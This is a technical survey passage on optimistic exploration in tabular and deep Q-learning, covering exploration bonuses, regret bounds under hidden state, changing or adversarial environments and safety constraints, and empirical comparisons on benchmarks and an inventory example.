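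When initial estimates are too low, a greedy agent may never try the best action. A reward bonus makes this worse, because it raises only the estimates of actions the agent has already taken. Suppose a state has two actions, worth 0.1 and 1, and both estimates start at 0. A greedy agent picks one at random, that action's estimate rises above 0, and the agent never tries the other. With probability 1/2 it picks the worse action and loses 0.9 on every play, and the bonus strengthens its preference for that action.

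Rashid and colleagues put the optimism outside the network. Their algorithm, OPIQ, uses

$$Q^+(s,a)=Q(s,a)+\frac{C}{(N(s,a)+1)^M}$$

both to choose actions and to compute targets, and keeps the reward bonus as well. With $C=H$, an untried action has a value of at least $H$ whatever non-negative number the network produces. With $C=10$ and $M=2$, the extra term is 10 before the first visit, 2.5 after it and 1.1 after the second. As $M$ grows, the term vanishes after a single visit and OPIQ becomes UCB-H.

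With a Q-table initialized at zero, OPIQ has the same $\sqrt{H^4SAT\iota}$ regret bound as UCB-H if $M\ge1$. Removing either the optimistic choice of actions or the reward bonus can make regret grow linearly in $T$ on simple problems. The theorem doesn't extend to the network version, which uses approximate counts and has no bound on the network's errors.

### Disagreement as a bonus

An ensemble can measure uncertainty without counting visits. The learner trains several networks from different random starting points and uses the spread of their estimates as the measure. Richard Chen and colleagues used this in 2017 to form an upper bound for each action. Suppose four networks estimate one action at 5, 5, 5 and 5 and another at 2, 4, 4 and 6. The first has the higher average, but adding one standard deviation gives 5 and 5.4, so the agent tries the second. Their method applied the bound only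 when choosing actions, not when computing targets. The main weakness is that the networks can give similar estimates that are all wrong, so the result isn't a confidence bound in the sense of Hoeffding's inequality.

Training many networks is expensive. *Contextual Similarity Distillation* (2025) approximates the variance of an ensemble with a single network.

Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use a different kind of error, one that the agent can measure exactly. Their method, VBE, draws several random networks $f_i$ and invents for each a reward under which $f_i$ is the true value function:

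$$R_i=f_i(s,a)-\gamma f_i(s',a').$$

A second network $\hat f_i$ is trained to estimate these values from the rewards, as in ordinary Q-learning. The bonus is the largest error $|\hat f_i(s,a)-f_i(s,a)|$ over all $i$, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum of estimated value and bonus.

Training $\hat f_i$ on the rewards $R_i$ carries errors back from later states. If the agent instead trained it directly on the outputs of $f_i$, the error at a pair would vanish after enough visits to that pair alone. Suppose $f_i$ is 3 at the current pair and 2 at the next one, with $\gamma=0.9$, so that $R_i=3-0.9\times 2=1.2$. If $\hat f_i$ is still only 0.5 at the next pair, the target for the current one is $1.2+0.9\times 0.5=1.65$. Even after the agent fits this target perfectly, the error is $3-1.65=1.35$, so the current pair keeps a bonus until the agent has learned about the next state.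 A purely local bonus fails on the combination lock because it does not carry errors back from later states.

VBE updates one of its extra networks per step, so it roughly doubles the computation of the base algorithm. The four designs differ most in how they treat actions the agent has never taken:

| Design | Value of an untried action | Theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward bonus from pseudo-counts | whatever the network produces | can have linear regret even in a table that starts at zero |
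| OPIQ | network output plus $C$ | regret bound of UCB-H for a table, none for a network |
| Upper bound from an ensemble | average plus disagreement | no regret bound |
| VBE | network output plus the error on random functions | high initial values with high probability, no regret bound |

Wahab and colleagues avoid the term "upper confidence bound" for their own method, because they can't establish that it produces a valid one.

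### Results on mazes and Atari games

Rashid and colleagues tested OPIQ on problems with rare rewards. On a chain of 100 states, a DQN with pseudo-count rewards didn't reliably find the goal, and OPIQ did better than all the alternatives. In a maze that the agents saw as an image, only OPIQ and versions of it with one component removed reached the goal. One of these versions differed from the pseudo-count DQN only in adding the count term when choosing actions. It explored far more of the maze, which is good evidence that optimism about untried actions mattered there.

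The hardest test of OPIQ was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an agent has to make a long series of correct moves before it scores any points. OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 12.5 million steps, a quarter of the usual training time, and scored higher than the other methods, though each method was run only four times.

Atari comparisons can mislead because a new bonus is often introduced together with a new base algorithm. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested every bonus with the same base algorithm, Rainbow, an improved DQN. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or on the seven games known for hard exploration. On games where exploration is easy, bonuses sometimes did worse than ε-greedy. Some of the progress that earlier papers credited to bonuses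 may therefore have come from other changes to the agent. The study predates OPIQ and covers reward bonuses, so it doesn't show whether optimism about untried actions would have done better under the same conditions.

Wahab and colleagues used a simple base algorithm, Double DQN, and replaced ε-greedy exploration with the bonus. VBE outperformed an ensemble method and two reward-bonus methods on several classic exploration problems. They also ran it on Atari games, mainly to show that it scales to images without changes.

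## Hidden state, changing environments and other broken assumptions

Very large state spaces and missing resets violate two assumptions behind the regret bound for UCB-H. The bound also assumes that the next state depends only on the state the learner observes and the action it takes, that rewards stay within a known range, and that the environment does not change between episodes.

### States that look alike

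Suppose an episode has two steps. At the start, going left gives no reward and going right gives 0.3. Both moves lead to a room that looks the same to the learner. In the room, opening a box gives 1 after a move left and 0 after a move right, while waiting always gives 0.5. The best policy, which requires no memory, is to go left and open the box, for a total of 1.

UCB-H doesn't settle on this policy because its table has a single entry for the value of the room. Once the bonuses are small, going right looks better by 0.3, so the learner goes right. Opening the box then stops yielding a reward, and the learner ends up going right and waiting, for a total of 0.8. Its estimate for going left, including the bonus, stays near 0.8, although the true value is 1.

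The estimate is no longer an upper bound because the noise in the targets doesn't have mean zero given the past. The box's average reward depends on how often the learner has been going left.

In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) analysed optimistic Q-learning in this situation. Their agent never resets. It keeps a summary of its history, such as the last few video frames, and updates that summary by a fixed rule. It runs discounted UCB Q-learning on a table with one entry for each summary-action pair.

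The guarantee depends on how much the summary leaves out. The *distortion* $\kappa$ measures this as the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories with the same summary. In the room, $\kappa$ is 1 because opening the box is worth 1 after some histories and 0 after others with the same summary.

With high probability, every estimate satisfies

$$Q(s,a)\ge Q^*(\text{history},a)-\frac{\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

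Mixing different histories can make an estimate too low by $\kappa$. The next state's value in the target may also be too low, and adding up these errors gives $\kappa+\gamma\kappa+\gamma^2\kappa+\dots$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a distortion of 0.1, an estimate can be 1 too low. (The algorithm in the paper's main text caps the stored estimates, but the proof covers a version that caps only the state values, as UCB-H does.)

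The final agent increases its discount factor over time, so that it plans further ahead as data accumulate. Compared with the best policy of any kind, including policies that use the whole history, its regret is at most

$$\tilde O\big((\sqrt{SA}+\tau)\,T^{4/5}\big)+4\kappa T,$$

leaving out smaller terms. $S$ is now the number of summaries, so the environment itself can be arbitrarily complicated. $\tau$ measures how long it takes for the average reward of the best summary-based policy to settle down, and $\kappa$ is the largest distortion for planning horizons of $\tau$ or more.

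The agent may therefore lose up to $4\kappa$ per step forever. On some problems, every policy that acts on the summary alone loses at least $\kappa$ per step, so this bound is within a factor of four of the best possible. But a learner can't lose more than 1 per step, so the guarantee is informative only if the distortion $\kappa$ is below 1/4. With 10 summaries and 5 actions, the constants and logarithms also keep the $T^{4/5}$ term above $T$ until about $3\times10^{19}$ steps. The planning horizon grows like $T^{1/5}$, so after a billion steps it is only about 60 steps long.

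The paper's own example is more encouraging. An agent runs a service station and sees only whether a customer is present. Each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service costs \$0.50 per step and always takes one step, while slow service is free and finishes at each step with probability 1/2. The chance of a new arrival depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, which the agent's summary doesn't include.

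Always serving slowly earns about \$0.09 per step, and always serving fast earns \$0.50. But serving only a few customers fast loses money, because slow service for the rest still keeps new customers away. An agent that tries a little fast service and measures the effect will go back to slow service.

In simulations, the optimistic Q-learner eventually learned that fast service was worthwhile. These runs used a bonus about a ninth as large as the theorem's and didn't discard old data. With the theorem's settings, improvement took a very long time.

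### When the environment changes

UCB-H has two problems after a change. Old samples bias its estimates, and its bonuses have become too small to make it look again.

Suppose there is a single state, each episode lasts one step, and $c=1$ and $\iota=20$. Action 1 gives an average reward of 0.5 and action 2 gives 0.3. After a million episodes, the learner has taken action 2 only about 840 times.

If the reward for action 1 now drops to 0.1, its estimate falls slowly because the average includes a million old rewards. The learner takes action 1 about 400,000 more times before it mostly switches to action 2.

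If the reward for action 2 rises to 1 instead, the learner can't detect the change until it next tries that action, which by now happens only about once in 41,000 episodes. It loses 0.5 per episode until then. If the change comes after a billion episodes, the interval between tries is about 1.2 billion episodes, so the run may double in length before the learner detects the change.

In *Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Parker and colleagues (2025) consider an environment that changes once, after episode $\bar K$. Their regret bound for UCB-H has an extra term, $H(K-\bar K)$, which is the maximum possible regret over the remaining episodes. They propose dividing the bonus by the estimated probability of the transition just observed, so that the learner explores more after transitions it estimates to be unlikely. They prove that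 this restores the usual bound if the probability estimates are accurate.

But the learner sees surprising transitions only for actions it takes. If a neglected action improves and nothing else changes, the new algorithm behaves like UCB-H until it happens to try that action. The theorem's bound doesn't appear to hold in that case.

### Restarting on a schedule

A simpler remedy is to start afresh from time to time. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, analysed this approach with an algorithm called RestartQ-UCB. They use *dynamic regret*, which compares the learner in each episode with the best policy for that episode. The bound depends on the total variation

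$$B=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{h=1}^H\Big[\max_{s,a}\big|r_h^{k+1}-r_h^k\big|+\max_{s,a}\big\|P_h^{k+1}-P_h^k\big\|_1\Big],$$

where the last term adds up the changes in probability over all next states. If one action at one step suddenly leads to a completely different state, $B$ rises by 2.

RestartQ-UCB divides the run into $D$ equal epochs and erases everything it has learned at the end of each. Within an epoch, it is essentially UCB-Advantage with an extra bonus, which covers the largest change in Q-values that the variation in that epoch allows.

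More restarts mean more relearning, and fewer restarts mean older data. Learning from scratch $D$ times costs about $\sqrt{H^2SATD}$. Outdated samples within an epoch can make values wrong by order $H^2$ times the epoch's variation, which adds up to about $HBT/D$ over the run. The two are equal at $D=(B^2T/SA)^{1/3}$, and the regret is then

$$\tilde O\big(H(SAB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}\big).$$

Mao and colleagues also prove a lower bound that is smaller only by a factor of $H^{1/3}$.

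The algorithm works equally well without the extra bonus, so the learner doesn't need to know the variation in each epoch. The estimates may then be too low, but only by a limited amount, as with distorted summaries. The learner still needs to know the total variation $B$ to choose $D$. A version called Double-Restart Q-UCB removes this requirement by using a bandit algorithm to try different restart frequencies, which adds regret of order $(HT)^{3/4}$.

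### Detecting changes

Restarting on a schedule is wasteful if changes are rare. For example, with $S=10$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and a billion steps, five abrupt changes that each redirect one action at one step give $B=10$, and the formula gives about 1,260 restarts. A learner that knew when the changes happened would restart five times.

In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) proved the first lower bound for $N$ abrupt changes, of order $\sqrt{H^2SANT}$. Each change can create a new problem as hard as the first. The bound grows only as $\sqrt T$ because $N$ is fixed, whereas a fixed variation budget $B$ allows more changes, each smaller, as the run gets longer.

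Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof for MASTER, an algorithm by Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo that had the best earlier guarantee for environments that change by an unknown amount. MASTER runs several copies of a learner on a random schedule. The proof conditions on an event that changes the schedule's probabilities but continues to use the original ones. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair it. They also calculate that MASTER's test for changes couldn't trigger in a tabular problem before about $10^{19}$ episodes.

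Their own method, DARLING, can restart any learner:

1. Run the learner normally, but set aside an occasional episode for probing and choose actions at random in it.
2. Use the probing data only to track the average reward and transition frequencies for each state, action and step.
3. When a statistical test finds that one of these averages has shifted, erase everything and restart.

Probing would reveal that action 2 has improved in the example above, because probing doesn't depend on which action the learner prefers. With UCBMQ as the learner, DARLING matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

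| Algorithm | Dynamic regret | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| RestartQ-UCB, $B$ known | $H(SAB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ | 79 million |
| Double-Restart Q-UCB, $B$ unknown | $H(SAB)^{1/3}T^{2/3}+(HT)^{3/4}$ | 111 million |
| DARLING with UCBMQ | $\sqrt{H^2SANT}$ | 5 million, if its conditions hold |

DARLING's theorem requires that random actions reach every state at every step with some minimum probability, and that there be enough time between changes to collect the probing data. Random actions almost never open the 20-step combination lock, for example, so noticing a change there could take millions of probes.

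The waiting time is a problem even when every state is easy to reach. In the example, the theorem's schedule initially probes in about one of every 300,000 episodes. If the changes are evenly spaced, about 55 probes occur before the first change. By then, each action in each state has about one sample at each step of the episode, which is too few to detect a change.

In experiments on ten problems of 50,000 episodes each, DARLING collected more reward than every competitor under abrupt changes, although nearly all the runs violated its conditions. On a problem of the usual size, the theorem's schedule would start at about 20 probes per 50,000 episodes, so some of the advantage may come from UCBMQ rather than from detecting changes.

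Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed how RestartQ-UCB restarts. They raise each estimate by the largest amount that the variation allows, instead of resetting it to its maximum, and restart only when recent rewards suggest that relearning would help. Together, the two changes reduced dynamic regret by 74% on random problems and by 45% on a changing combination lock. A third variant, built on a randomised form of Q-learning, reduced it by 91% on the lock.

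None of these variants has a regret guarantee. A learner that watches its rewards also can't detect that a neglected action has improved, because its own rewards stay the same. When Nonaka and colleagues tuned RestartQ-UCB, a statistical bonus of zero worked best, but the proof doesn't hold with that setting. The result is less surprising because high initial values can be enough without a bonus when transitions are deterministic, as they were in the random problems and nearly were on the lock.

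### Rewards chosen by an adversary

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the choices match. UCB-H has no randomness except in breaking ties, so an opponent who knows the algorithm can predict its choice and pick the other side every time. The learner then wins nothing, although either always choosing heads or always choosing tails, whichever was better, would have won at least half the rounds.

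With arbitrary changes, optimism can't help because the averages of past rewards don't predict the next one, so the learner has to randomise. $B$ can also grow in proportion to $T$, and the dynamic regret bound then does too. Work on adversarial rewards therefore sets a more modest goal, comparing the learner with the best *fixed* policy in hindsight.

Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi (2026), in *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs*, study this setting with known transition probabilities. Their algorithms choose a randomised policy that would have done well so far, with a penalty that keeps it from becoming deterministic. Their regret bounds are smaller than the usual worst-case order, $\sqrt{H^2SAK}$ in our notation, when rewards vary little over time or when the best policy loses little. The algorithms aren't forms of Q-learning, and most of these refinements remain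 unproved when the transition probabilities are unknown.

### Learning alongside other learners

Other learners are usually less hostile than an adversary, but they adapt. The rewards and transition probabilities one player faces change whenever another player changes policy.

If the others change slowly, restarts may be enough. Mao and colleagues consider a learner with one teammate who receives the same rewards but whose actions it can't see. Suppose that, across all states and steps, the teammate changes its choice of action at most about $T^\beta$ times. Each change adds at most a constant to $B$, so the learner's regret grows like $T^{(\beta+2)/3}$. With $\beta=1/2$ and a million steps, this is about 100,000. Regret is measured against the best response to what the teammate actually does, so a poor teammate can still keep the team's reward low.

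When the learner can see the opponent's actions, it can treat the pair of actions as a single choice. Yu Bai, Chi Jin and Tiancheng Yu took this approach in 2020 with *Optimistic Nash Q-learning*, an algorithm for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For every state and pair of actions, it keeps an upper estimate that is optimistic for one player and a lower estimate that is optimistic for the other. It then treats the estimates in each state as a small game and computes randomised choices from which neither player expects to gain by deviating, rather than taking the largest entry. In matching pennies, each player would choose heads half the time.

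The transition probabilities for a pair of actions don't change when a player changes policy, so the confidence bounds from UCB-H apply again. But the table grows with the product of the players' action counts, so ten players with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions.

*V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by storing only the values of states. In each state, every player chooses among its own actions with a bandit algorithm designed for adversarial rewards, which handles changes in the other players' behaviour. The state values update incrementally, as in Q-learning. A player doesn't need to see the others' actions, and the number of samples needed depends on the size of the largest action set of any single player, which here is five.

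In two-player games with opposed interests, V-learning finds a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. With more players or partly shared interests, it finds only a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' random choices may depend on a shared signal, or a weaker version of one. The argument against fixed table entries for a player's own actions doesn't apply to V-learning, which has no such entries to go out of date.

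### False and extreme rewards

Some rewards may be false because of faulty sensors or tampering. If 200 of 1,000 rewards for an action read 0 when the true reward was 1, the average is too low by 0.2. After a million plays, the UCB1 bonus for an action with 1,000 samples is 0.17, too small to offset this error. Hoeffding's inequality covers random errors, which partly cancel, but false rewards can all be wrong in the same direction.

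If the learner had an upper bound $C$ on the total corruption, it could add $C/n$ to the bonus after $n$ visits. In a bandit, it would then play a bad action with gap $\Delta$ on the order of $C/\Delta$ more times, which adds regret of order $C$.

Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi obtain a bound without telling the learner $C$. They measure corruption as the largest change to any reward at each step, added up over all steps and episodes. Let $U$ be $H^2\log K$ times the sum of $1/\Delta$ over all bad combinations of state, action and step. The regret is then of order

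$$U+\sqrt{UC}.$$

With $U=10{,}000$, a corruption of 100 raises the bound from 10,000 to 11,000, and a corruption of a million raises it to 110,000. If corruption grows in proportion to the number of episodes, the bound grows like $\sqrt K$ up to logarithms, as it does with an adversary. This result also requires known transition probabilities, so it doesn't show that UCB-H tolerates corruption.

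*Heavy-tailed* rewards are accurate but occasionally enormous. Suppose action 1 always gives 0.45, and action 2 gives 1,000 with probability 1/2,000 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. After 200 tries of action 2, there is a 90% chance that the learner has received only zeros. In that case, with one-step episodes, $c=1$ and $\iota=20$, its estimate for action 2 is about 0.42, including the exploration bonus, and it may stop choosing the better action.

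Hoeffding's inequality doesn't justify this bonus because the rewards aren't between 0 and 1. A bonus based on the true range would be 1,000 times larger. If the variance has a known upper bound, a common remedy is to divide the samples into groups, average each group and take the median of the averages. A few extreme rewards then affect only a few groups. The bonus still has to reflect the variance, which is about 500 in this example. The ordinary Q-learning update would also have to change because it keeps only one running average.

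### Limits on harm while learning

Regret counts only lost reward, so a learner can have low regret and still cause damage that the reward doesn't measure, even when every assumption of the theorem holds.

A *constrained* MDP adds a second signal, utility, whose average must not fall below a set level. Suppose fast work gives a reward of 1 and no utility, slow work gives a reward of 0.4 and a utility of 1, and the average utility must be at least 0.5. UCB-H would learn to always choose fast work. The best permitted policy chooses fast work half the time, for an average reward of 0.7, so no policy with a single fixed action is optimal.

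Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced Triple-Q for such problems. It keeps one Q-table for reward, another for utility, and a *virtual queue*, which is a running estimate of how far utility has fallen short so far. The learner takes the action with the highest combined score

$$Q^{\text{reward}}(s,a)+w\,Q^{\text{utility}}(s,a),$$

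where the weight $w$ is proportional to the queue. In the example, fast work has a score of 1 and slow work has $0.4+w$. The learner works fast until the accumulated shortfall pushes $w$ above 0.6, then works slowly until the queue shrinks again. The queue deliberately overestimates the shortfall, which makes the learner slightly too cautious.

The regret is at most $\tilde O\big(H^4\sqrt{SA}\,K^{4/5}/\delta\big)$, where $\delta$ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the constraint. In the example $\delta$ is 0.5, because working slowly all the time gives a utility of 1. When $K$ is large enough, the total violation is zero, both on average and with high probability. This was the first such guarantee for a model-free algorithm without a simulator. With $S=10$, $A=5$, $H=10$ and $\delta=1$, the regret bound falls below the trivial limit of $HK$ only after about $2\times10^{19}$ episodes,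 ignoring constants and logarithms.

The zero-violation guarantee applies to the total over the whole run, so a learner can violate the constraint in its first thousand episodes and make up for it later by being more careful than necessary. That may be acceptable for a budget or an average delay, but not for an injury, which later caution can't undo.

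## Performance in experiments and applied decision problems

UCB-H learns too slowly to be useful on most test problems when it uses the bonus its theorem requires. Experimenters therefore use a smaller bonus, which speeds up learning but means that the theorem no longer applies to the version they test.

### How far experimenters shrink the bonus

In the experiments for *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret*, Zhang and colleagues set $\iota=1$ and $c=1$, which leaves a bonus of $\sqrt{H^3/n}$ after $n$ visits. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, kept the logarithm but used $0.1\,V_{\max}\sqrt{\iota/n}$, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest value of any state. Ménard and colleagues chose

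$$\min\Big\{\sqrt{\frac1n}+\frac{H-h+1}{n},\;H-h+1\Big\},$$

and Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Posterior Sampling via Learning Rate Randomization*, used the same formula.

The table gives the bonus at the first step of an episode after 100 visits, as a percentage of the largest possible value. The last column shows the theorem's bonus with $c=1$. Both columns use $\iota=25$ where a logarithm appears.

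| Experiment | $H$ | Bonus used | Bonus in the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, largest problem | 10 | 32% | 158% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 32 | 5% | 283% |
| Tiapkin and colleagues, grid | 50 | 1.2% | 354% |
| Ménard and colleagues | 100 | 1.1% | 500% |

A smaller bonus may not cover the noise in an estimate. With the bonus of Zhang and colleagues and $H=10$, the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality limits the chance of such a failure to about 3% for one table entry at one visit count. But their largest problem has 1,500 entries, many with thousands of visits, so a union bound over all of them gives no useful limit. With the bonus of Agrawal and colleagues, the limit is 97% even for a single entry.

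The estimates may still be upper bounds most of the time, because the inequality allows for next-state values anywhere between 0 and the maximum, and in many problems the states that can follow an action have similar values. Ménard and colleagues admit that their bonus doesn't always give valid confidence intervals, but point out that it does for an action with no visits. The learner therefore still tries every action at least once in the states it reaches.

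### Checking optimism from logs

A user who has shrunk the bonus can look for signs that it is now too small. Before each episode, record the learner's estimate $V_1^k(s_1^k)$ for the starting state, and afterwards record the total reward $G_k$. If the estimates are upper bounds, $V_1^k(s_1^k)$ is at least the optimal value, which is at least the expected total reward of the learner's policy. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

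$$\sum_{k=1}^K\big[G_k-V_1^k(s_1^k)\big]\le H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

For $H=10$, 10,000 episodes and $\delta=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 1,500, or 0.15 per episode. If the average reward exceeds the average estimate by more than 0.15, some estimates were almost certainly too low. The same comparison works from any later step, counting only the reward collected from that step on.

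When the bonus is large enough for the proof, the user can also calculate an upper limit on the regret from this log, without knowing the optimal policy. If the estimates average 6.2 and the rewards average 5.9, the regret is at most $0.3+0.15=0.45$ per episode. This calculation isn't valid with a shrunken bonus, because the optimal value may then be above the estimate.

Passing the check is weak evidence because the worst failures don't show up in the log. In the two-step example, going left is worth 0.6 and going right is worth 0.76. Suppose the estimate for left is 0.61 and the estimate for right has fallen to 0.5. The learner goes left every time and earns 0.6 on average, just under its estimate. The log looks normal, but the learner never corrects its estimate for right because it never goes right.

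To detect a table entry that is too low, the user has to force some neglected actions and then let the learner continue normally. The returns from a hundred forced moves to the right would average about 0.76, with a margin of 0.15 at 99% confidence, which is enough to show that an entry of 0.5 is too low. A low average would not show that the entry is high enough, since the learner may have played badly after the forced move. On a small simulated problem, a much better test is to compute $Q^*$ by working backwards from the last step and count the table entries below it.

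### UCB-H against other learners

Four sets of experiments compare UCB-H with learners that explore differently or store a model. Greedy-UCBVI in the table is a version of UCBVI that uses less computation by looking only one step ahead in its model. PSRL is posterior sampling with a stored model.

| Source | Problems | Tuning | Order, lowest regret first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ménard and colleagues | grid with 50 states, $H=100$; 8 runs | same bonus for all | UCBVI, Greedy-UCBVI, UCBMQ, UCB-H |
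| Tiapkin and colleagues | grid with 100 states, $H=50$, and chain with 15 states, $H=30$; 4 runs | same bonus for UCB-H and UCBVI; own settings for the rest | model-based methods, RandQL, UCB-H |
| Agrawal and colleagues | random chains and 16-state grids, $H=32$; 10 instances of each | bonus or noise constants tuned separately | PSQL, then RLSVI and Staged-RandQL, UCB-H |

The fourth and largest is *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022), which introduced a benchmark called Colosseum with 20 problems in each of four settings.

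UCB-H comes last in every row, but it has done better against more closely related algorithms. It had the lowest regret in the 2025 experiments with AMB, though it did worse than Q-EarlySettled-LowCost in the tests of rare policy changes, which also included UCB-B. In those tests, Zhang and colleagues chose the constants for their own algorithm and took the settings for the older ones from earlier public code, so the tuning may not have been equal.

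Ménard and colleagues tested the algorithms on a grid with a reward of 1 in the far corner and none elsewhere, where a move goes astray with probability 0.15. All the algorithms used the same bonus, so the advantage of UCBVI, which learns a model, comes from how it uses its data. UCBVI needs only one episode to pass information from the last step back to the first, while a Q-learner needs at least $H$ episodes, a severe handicap with $H=100$.

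Colosseum measured the same disadvantage on a wider range of problems. Each run lasted 500,000 steps, with 20 runs per problem, and the experimenters chose each algorithm's settings by random search on randomly generated problems. Regret is scaled so that 0 is the best policy and 1 means, in these problems, collecting practically none of the available reward. In the two episodic settings, UCB Q-learning had average regret of 0.81 and 0.83, compared with 0.30 and 0.35 for PSRL.

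In the first of these settings, where the environment sometimes replaces the learner's action with a random one, PSRL had lower regret than UCB Q-learning on 18 of the 20 problems and tied on the other two. UCB Q-learning scored 0.90 or worse on 12 of the 20. On two versions of DeepSea, a family of hard exploration problems, it scored 0.64 and 0.52, while PSRL scored 0.01 or less. So half a million steps were not enough for UCB Q-learning even on problems that reward systematic exploration. According to *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, random replacements hurt Q-learning in particular because a single bad outcome can distort an estimate, and correcting the error takes many samples.

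PSRL performed best even though it often ran out of time. Colosseum gave each run ten minutes, after which the learner stopped learning and continued with its last best policy. PSRL reached this limit in every run on nine of the 20 problems, while UCB Q-learning always finished in time.

In the settings without resets, results could depend on computing time. On the problems without random replacements, an optimistic Q-learner averaged 0.38 (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for a version of PSRL with a computationally demanding sampling step and 0.28 for the model-based UCRL2. On three mazes with several rooms, the Q-learner scored 0.02 or less, while PSRL never finished and scored 1.00. UCRL2 matched the Q-learner on one of these mazes and scored 0.66 and 0.78 on the others. With random replacements, the Q-learner's average rose to 0.85, and UCRL2 did much better at 0.17. A model-free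 learner is therefore a reasonable but risky choice when computation is scarcer than data.

RandQL, the algorithm of Tiapkin and colleagues, uses random learning rates instead of a bonus. It keeps several copies of the Q-table, ten in the experiments, and updates each with its own learning rate, drawn from a Beta distribution with mean $H/(H+n)$. With $H=10$ and $n=90$, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.03. A copy that by chance gives extra weight to good outcomes ends up with a high estimate, and the learner acts on the highest estimate among the copies. The copies differ less as visits accumulate, so the optimism shrinks, as a bonus does.

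RandQL had lower regret than UCB-H but higher regret than the model-based methods. Only Staged-RandQL, a version that updates in stages, has a proven regret bound, and it learned more slowly than RandQL even with shortened stages.

**Posterior sampling on Q-values.** PSQL, by Agrawal and colleagues, keeps one table of Q-values and uses the usual learning rate. It treats each estimate as the mean of a normal distribution whose standard deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of visits. It then draws one value per action and takes the action with the highest draw, instead of adding a bonus. An action with few visits sometimes gets a very high draw, so the algorithm returns to it occasionally rather than trying it repeatedly until the uncertainty is gone.

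In the chain problems, the learner starts at the left end and moves in the intended direction with probability between 0.7 and 0.95. In the grids, it slips sideways two times out of three, and some squares are holes that end the episode without reward. Reaching the goal earlier gives a larger reward. PSQL had clearly lower regret than the other algorithms, and its results varied least between runs.

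Agrawal and colleagues tuned UCB-H's bonus to do as well as possible on these problems, which made the constants unusually favourable to it. The comparison with random learning rates is less even, because they used Staged-RandQL, the slower version, with the prior settings from its original paper. The proof for PSQL uses a standard deviation of $8\sqrt{H^3/n}$, but on the same scale the experiments used one about 320 times smaller.

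The version of PSQL with the lowest regret, which uses a single random draw for the next state in its target, has no proven regret bound either. The version with a proof uses the highest of several draws, which makes the target optimistic. It did slightly worse, though still much better than UCB-H. Tiapkin and colleagues saw the same pattern in RandQL, where acting on one randomly chosen copy slightly outperformed acting on the highest. The proven versions of PSQL and RandQL have the same regret bound as UCB-H up to logarithmic factors, so the bounds don't predict these rankings. On small problems like these, requiring an upper bound for every action seems to cause more exploration than necessary.

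**ε-greedy exploration.** None of these tabular comparisons includes ε-greedy Q-learning, and its failure on the combination lock is weak evidence about easier problems. The closest test is by Tiapkin and colleagues, who compare the adaptive-cell Q-learning of Sinclair and colleagues with a deep Q-network whose rate of random exploration fell from 100% to 10%. In this test, a learner moves around a disc for 30 steps and earns more reward the closer it gets to a target point.

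When the reward was visible from far away, the adaptive cells did better than the network. Part of this difference is unrelated to exploration, because the network also has to learn to represent the values. When only a small area gave any reward, the network did worst of all the methods tested, but a second network that explored through an ensemble did about as well as the adaptive version of RandQL. A model-based method needed the fewest episodes but took 0.15 seconds per episode, compared with 0.04 for the adaptive cells with bonuses.

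### An inventory problem

All these experiments used simulated problems, where it is easy to run another million episodes. A shop that orders one product every morning would collect only one step of data a day.

The shop has room for 10 units. Each morning it checks its stock and orders up to 5 units, which arrive before opening. The supplier doesn't deliver or charge for units that don't fit. A unit costs \$2 and sells for \$4, and each unit left in the evening costs \$0.50 to store. Demand is random, with a distribution that may depend on the day of the week, and customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere.

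Each episode is one week, so $H=7$. With $S=11$ and $A=6$, the table has 462 entries. Sunday's leftover stock becomes Monday's starting state, which is allowed because the theorem holds for any sequence of starting states. But the learner's objective assigns no value to stock left at the end of the week, so a real shop would want a longer episode or a credit for leftover units.

The lowest possible daily profit is $-\$15$, for a full order, a full shelf and no customers. The highest is \$40. The rescaled reward is therefore

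$$r=\frac{\text{profit}+15}{55},$$

and one unit of reward is worth \$55. Profits are random even for a given stock and order, and Jin and colleagues note that their results extend to random rewards.

Suppose the shop plans to learn for ten years, or 520 weeks, with a failure probability of 0.05. Then $\iota$ is about 16, and with $c=1$ the first bonus is $\sqrt{7^3\times16}\approx74$, or roughly \$4,100, although a week's total cannot exceed 7. The bonus stays at 7 or more for the first 112 visits, so the estimated value of any stock level on Sunday stays at its cap until the learner has tried each of the six orders at least 113 times. That takes 678 weeks, or 13 years, even if the shop has the same stock every Sunday.

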